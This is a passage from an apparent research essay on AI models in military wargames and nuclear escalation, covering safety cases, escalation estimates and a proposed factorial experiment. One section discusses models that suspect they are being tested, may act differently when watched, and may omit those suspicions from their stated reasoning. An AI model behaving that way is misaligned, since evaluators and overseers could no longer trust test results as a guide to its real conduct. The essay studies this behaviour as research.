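Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Ordinary benchmarks can't supply that evidence. Drinkall similarly argues that tests of factual recall and coding are poorly suited to military planning, where a decision rarely has one correct answer. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. The games are useful for finding failures, but an agent may still be unsafe if they find none.

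Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that people must make the decisions but wants the US Department of War to use models to understand escalation. Peters imagines a model estimating China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks, a 20% chance of no response, and a 12% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Peters argues that if models predict such responses better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

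Nuclear powers have never fought a war with each other, so planners can't check whether a 12% estimate should be 1% or 40%. Running the game thousands of times would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, avoids this problem by giving up on prediction. It argues that AI can map plausible routes to escalation and examine millions of scenarios where a staff would examine a handful. This is a better use of the existing simulations than prediction, because even an improbable route can reveal a weakness in a plan. But millions of runs by one model may repeat the same few routes. Leaders who see those routes will also be influenced by them, so Matlin's demand for a safety case would still apply.

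### Would models behave the same outside a test?

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one test of how well its behavior matched its developer's intentions. A simulation with color-coded nations and a numbered list of actions must be at least as easy to recognize as a test.

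A model that suspects it is being tested could arm less or more than it would in real use. It might show restraint because it expects someone to grade its behavior, or it might treat the crisis as a game with no victims and play to win. In one variation, Rivera and colleagues told their agents that the game was only a simulation, and in most cases the buildup followed the same trend. But those models were from 2023, and the variation doesn't show what a model would do if it believed the consequences were real.

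A model's suspicion that it is in a game matters more for some uses than others. When Johns Hopkins APL has a model play an enemy leader in an exercise, the model is right to think it is in a game, and other games are a fair guide to its behavior. A model advising on an actual defense budget is not in a game, so games may be a worse guide to what it will do. Researchers could vary how much a scenario looks like a test, from an obvious exercise to a realistic stack of staff papers, and check whether arming changes with the model's suspicion. Models might leave their suspicions out of their written reasoning, so a lack of stated suspicion would not guarantee that they believed the situation was real.

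### Crossing the causes

The experiment League and Dawson want first would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model. It would compare free-form moves with a menu, and self-chosen goals with assigned ones, in a few hundred games. It should include all four combinations, because causes can depend on each other. These invented figures show the average number of arms purchases per game:

| | No assigned goal | Assigned goal |
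|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | 4 | 5 |
| Menu | 5 | 12 |

Compared with the top-left cell, adding only a goal raises purchases by one, and so does adding only a menu. An experimenter who tested each change separately would therefore expect 6 purchases with both, but the actual number is 12. Neither the goal nor the menu alone explains the increase.

A larger experiment could cross the other main causes in the same way, with a menu throughout so that the referee doesn't have to interpret moves:

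| What varies | Versions | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models in fixed versions | Effect of the models' training and design |
| Prompt | With and without an expansionist goal | Effect of the assigned role |
| Referee | A plain list of events, or an account by a referee model | Escalation added by the referee |
| Rival | A copy, the other model, or a program that arms at a set rate | Effect of shared leanings, and how strongly the model reacts |

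This gives 24 combinations, or 960 games at 40 per combination. Half the games would have the goal and half would not, and likewise for the referee, so every game would help answer several questions. If about half of all games ended in nuclear use, the experiment would measure the average effect of a goal to within about 6 percentage points. It would measure how much that effect depends on the referee less precisely, to within about 13 points.

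The experimenters should record arms purchases separately from attacks, and run the program at several rates of arming so that they can calculate a reaction coefficient. They should also use several wordings of each prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Even this design would not separate the effects of training text from those of safety training, because two finished models differ in both. To separate them, a developer would have to enter versions of one model that differ only in their training text or only in the human ratings used in their safety training.
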